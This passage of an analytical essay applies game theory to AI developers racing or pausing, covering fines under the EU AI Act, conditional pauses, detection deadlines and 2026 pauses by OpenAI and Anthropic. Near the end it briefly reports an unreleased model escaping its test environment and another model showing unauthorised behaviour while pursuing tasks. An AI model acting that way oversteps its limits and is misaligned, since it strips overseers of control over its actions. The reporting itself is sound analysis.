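| None | – | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Lower T to 750 | T − R | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Raise S to 230 | P − S | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
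| Raise R to 550 | T − R and R − P | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Lower P to 350 | P − S and R − P | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Raising R helps more than lowering T by the same amount, because it reduces the temptation and also increases the gain from mutual restraint.

On the LSE blog, Mengel advised reducing the risk of cooperating, whereas Gächter and colleagues later recommended raising the gain from it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the arithmetic supports the later advice, because reducing the risk by raising S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects, does not change the equilibrium threshold.

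Mengel's advice fits a stag hunt better. In the earlier stag hunt between two developers (T = 4, R = 5, P = 0, S = −2.2), a company needed to be 69 percent confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. Raising S to −1 lowers that threshold to 50 percent. The better advice therefore depends partly on which game the developers are in.

Raising R with a subsidy also costs a government money for every company that holds back, whereas it never has to collect a fine if the threat of one deters every company from racing.

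### How large must a fine be?

A fixed fine deters racing less as the stakes grow. Suppose a regulator fines a company 350 for racing while its rival holds back. The temptation is 300, so the fine leaves the company worse off racing than holding back. If every payoff doubles, the temptation becomes 600 and the same fine is too small to deter racing.

A fine that takes a share f of the company's payoff keeps pace with the stakes. It removes the temptation when fT is larger than T − R, or

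f > (T − R)/T

The right-hand side is TEMPT, which is 0.38 in this game and 0.17 in the original one. If the regulator fines every company that races, including one whose rival is also racing, restraint is better against a racing rival only when f exceeds (P − S)/P, which is RISK, or 0.55 in both games. These figures assume the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only half, the fines must be twice as large, and doubling 0.55 gives a fine of 110 percent of the payoff, which may be impossible to collect.

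Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. It equals 15 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. It would be only 0.15 percent for a company with €10 billion, but the proportional rule raises that company's maximum fine to €300 million.

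For large developers, the maximum fine grows with the size of the business. It may still be too small, since three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic more than $11.5 billion. At that quarter's rate, 3 percent of OpenAI's annual turnover is about $0.8 billion. If breaking a rule had let OpenAI close a tenth of the gap with Anthropic for a year, it would have brought in an extra $1.9 billion.

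That is revenue, not profit, and OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the same quarter, so the comparison is rough. For a company that keeps a fifth of its turnover as profit, a fine of 3 percent of turnover is 15 percent of profit, which is still slightly below the TEMPT of our milder game. But the Act counts turnover in the previous financial year, so if a company's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1 percent of its current turnover.

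The Act fines companies for breaking its rules, so a company that follows all of them can still develop its models as fast as it likes.

Experiments suggest that sanctions increase cooperation, at least on a small scale. In the main regression from *Institutions and Cooperation*, sanctions had a coefficient of 0.310 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.078, which is enough to raise cooperation from 50 to about 58 percent among people who changed partners. Among people who kept the same partner, the coefficient was 0.208 higher, which corresponds to a rise from 50 to about 63 percent. Rival developers meet repeatedly, so the second figure is probably more relevant. But the regression only distinguishes between experiments with and without sanctions, so we can't use it to work out how large a fine should be.

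### A pause that ends when someone breaks it

Companies could also punish each other by resuming the race. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers. In a conditional pause of this kind, a company commits to stop or slow development as long as its rivals do the same.

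Suppose our two companies agree to pause for a year and one of them secretly carries on. The other discovers this after a share d of the year and immediately resumes. The company that broke the pause earns at the rate T until then and at the rate P afterwards, for a total of

dT + (1 − d)P

Keeping the pause would have earned it R. Breaking the pause doesn't pay when

d < (R − P)/(T − P)

With T = 800, R = 500 and P = 400, the limit is 100/400, or 0.25, so the rival has three months to discover the breach. In the original game, the rival has nine months. Multiplying every payoff by 10 changes neither deadline. The limit is 1 minus the equilibrium threshold for δ, because both calculations compare a temporary gain of T − R with a later loss of R − P.

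Fast detection also protects the company that keeps its word. It gets S until it discovers the breach and P afterwards, so its loss shrinks from P − S to d(P − S). In the next table, a mutual pause always gives each company 500 and mutual racing gives each 400. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to keep the pause for a company to do better by keeping it too.

| Share of the year before detection | Company that breaks the pause | Company that keeps it | Type of game | Confidence needed |
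|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 180 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 0.5 | 600 | 290 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 0.25 | 500 | 345 | Borderline | 100% |
| 0.1 | 440 | 378 | Stag hunt | 27% |
| 0.05 | 420 | 389 | Stag hunt | 12% |

If rivals can detect a breach within about five weeks, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt that needs only modest trust. Detection also has to be reliable. In this game, if a rival either spots a breach at once or never does, the chance of spotting it must be above 75 percent.

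The threat to resume racing must also be believable. With these payoffs it is, because a company that discovers a breach does better by racing (400) than by continuing to hold back (180). In Chicken, mutual racing is so dangerous that the deceived company would rather keep holding back. Its rival knows this and can break the pause without expecting retaliation. A high risk of catastrophe makes mutual restraint more valuable but can also make a conditional pause harder to enforce.

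### When a lead can't be undone

The calculation assumes that the company that broke the pause loses its whole advantage as soon as its rival resumes. Suppose instead that it keeps a share h of the advantage, T − P, for the rest of the year. Breaking the pause then doesn't pay when

d < (c − h)/(1 − h)

where c is the old limit, (R − P)/(T − P). In the game with c = 0.25, keeping a tenth of the advantage cuts the time for detection from three months to two. Keeping a fifth cuts it to about three weeks. If the company keeps a quarter or more, no detection is fast enough. The original game leaves far more room: even when the company keeps a quarter of its advantage, its rival has eight months.

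A one-day breach would hardly give anyone a lasting lead, so h should depend on how long the breach lasts. A company might need five weeks to reach a capability that its rival could never match. A rival that discovered the breach in week four could still restore the balance, but one that discovered it in week six would be too late, even though the simple formula allows three months. If the lead continues after the pause ends, the gain from breaking the pause is even larger.

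Both the deadline for detection and the value of a lead depend on how quickly rivals can catch up, which is disputed.

### Can anyone see a breach in time?

Some developers have offered to let outsiders monitor their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that this work had begun, and he also proposed legislation.

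Rivals may learn less from such evaluators than the evaluators learn themselves. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That fear is reasonable in a race, since openness would lower the company's payoff for holding back. An evaluator could tell rivals whether a company was keeping to a pause without revealing how its technology works, but they would have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access might not settle the matter quickly.

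A simpler check would use a single number, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses over time. He proposed common limits, based on loss and other measures, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed the drawbacks of the measure.

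One drawback of a limit on pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore keep to the limit and still race through reinforcement learning. The limit would then lower T by less than it seemed to, and a rival that monitored only the loss might never find out.

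A company could also manipulate its measured loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observed that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still thought a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

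The exchange of data was a small act of cooperation. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan wrote that he was responding in kind. Each side risked little, as in the small first rounds of Andreoni and Samuelson's experiments, so the exchange is weak evidence about whether either would hold back a valuable model.

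### Protecting a company that holds back alone

A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do commits itself to accepting S if they race. Anthropic came close to making such a promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

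But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Version 3.0 of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, removed the core commitment to pause, as PC Gamer reported. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still addresses rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

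The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities, allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so a newer version may treat rivals differently.

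Clauses like these reduce P − S, because a company that is alone in showing restraint can move part of the way from S towards P. They reduce T − R less. A rival that defects can expect some response, but the clauses permit a response without requiring one, and rigorous confirmation takes time, which lengthens d. If several companies adopt the last condition in OpenAI's clause, a company that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival must keep them above that rival's level, so the two can't use the clause to push each other lower and lower.

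We can't infer a company's motives from such a clause. A company looking for an excuse to race would include it, but so would one that sincerely wanted restraint, since pausing alone might achieve little while others raced.

A law that binds every developer protects each of them from being the only one to hold back. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back by itself can lose ground, and that under common rules each developer would know what its rivals had to do. Amodei's proposals for legislation include speed limits and outside audits, but he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A national law protects domestic companies from losing ground to each other but not to foreign rivals, which is why he also wants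 coordination with China.

Companies could also make an agreement that takes effect only once all the important rivals have signed it. A company that signed first would then lose nothing if the others refused. This loosely resembles public goods games in which the group gets the benefit only if contributions reach a threshold. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* reports more cooperation in these games than in ordinary ones, with a coefficient of 0.285, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 57 percent.

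### Making mutual restraint worth more

The gain from mutual restraint grows if companies would bear more of the loss from an accident, as in the earlier example where a loss of 20 raised K from 0.16 to 0.81. It also grows if governments reserve contracts or other benefits for companies that join a pause. Benefits that companies would receive whether or not they raced don't increase this gain. Shared safety research, for instance, could raise P as much as R.

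Sharing the prize would also make racing less tempting. In the earlier example, the first company to reach a milestone won an extra prize of 4, and the payoffs were T = 12, R = 7, P = 6 and S = 1.8. If the winner had to give half the prize to its rival, T would fall to 10 and S would rise to 3.8. The gain from mutual restraint would stay at 1, but K would rise from 0.10 back to 0.16, its value without the prize.

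Amodei hopes that the market will reward restraint. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice after recruits told them this was why they had chosen Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The recruitment advantage mainly raises S, because it lasts only until rivals copy the practice. The practice may survive after that if no company wants to be the one without it. Recruitment could be a good incentive to adopt practices that cost little compared with the value of good staff. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up a large commercial lead, although Amodei says that Anthropic has sometimes done so.

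Talking changes what people expect from each other without changing the payoffs. *Institutions and Cooperation* reports a coefficient of 0.866 (standard error 0.143) for communication and −0.697 (0.277) for its interaction with K, which means that talking helps most where interests conflict most. If 0.866 is the effect at K = 0, talking would raise cooperation from 50 to 68 percent in the harsh game, where K is 0.16, and from 50 to 61 percent in the original one, where K is 0.59. A regression without K gives 0.528 for communication, about what that assumption predicts for a game with a middling K.

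This is encouraging for AI developers if their K is low. But the regression compares different experiments, in which people played for small sums and could usually say what they liked to each other. Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on, so AI developers might need a government's permission to talk in the same way.

### Companies that delayed on their own

Several recent decisions were made without an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to that incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking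 ability. Liu reported that the pause on reinforcement learning for OpenAI's newest models lasted two weeks, while the largest planned run remained on hold. New monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. A successor came out in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

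If rivals were racing, a company that delayed chose S over P, which a profit-seeking company would never do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The delays are therefore some evidence that waiting was not the less profitable choice for these particular models, or that OpenAI cared about more than profit, but they don't show which.

A model that exceeds its instructions may be a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and releasing it could bring lawsuits or regulation. Beaumont noted that the September announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company also loses less by releasing a model late if it can't serve more customers, and Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Some readers quoted by Liu suspected that "safety" might become a convenient explanation for training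 runs that had gone badly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a delay was really for safety.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also promised not to use any model that advanced the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. The waiting period is meant to guard against a lead that rivals might be unable to undo, in which each model speeds up work on the next.

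Critics thought the 14-day waiting period was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Because Anthropic gives up little by waiting 14 days, rivals can't infer much about how much more it would give up. A longer wait would tell them more, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei expected the delay might grow.
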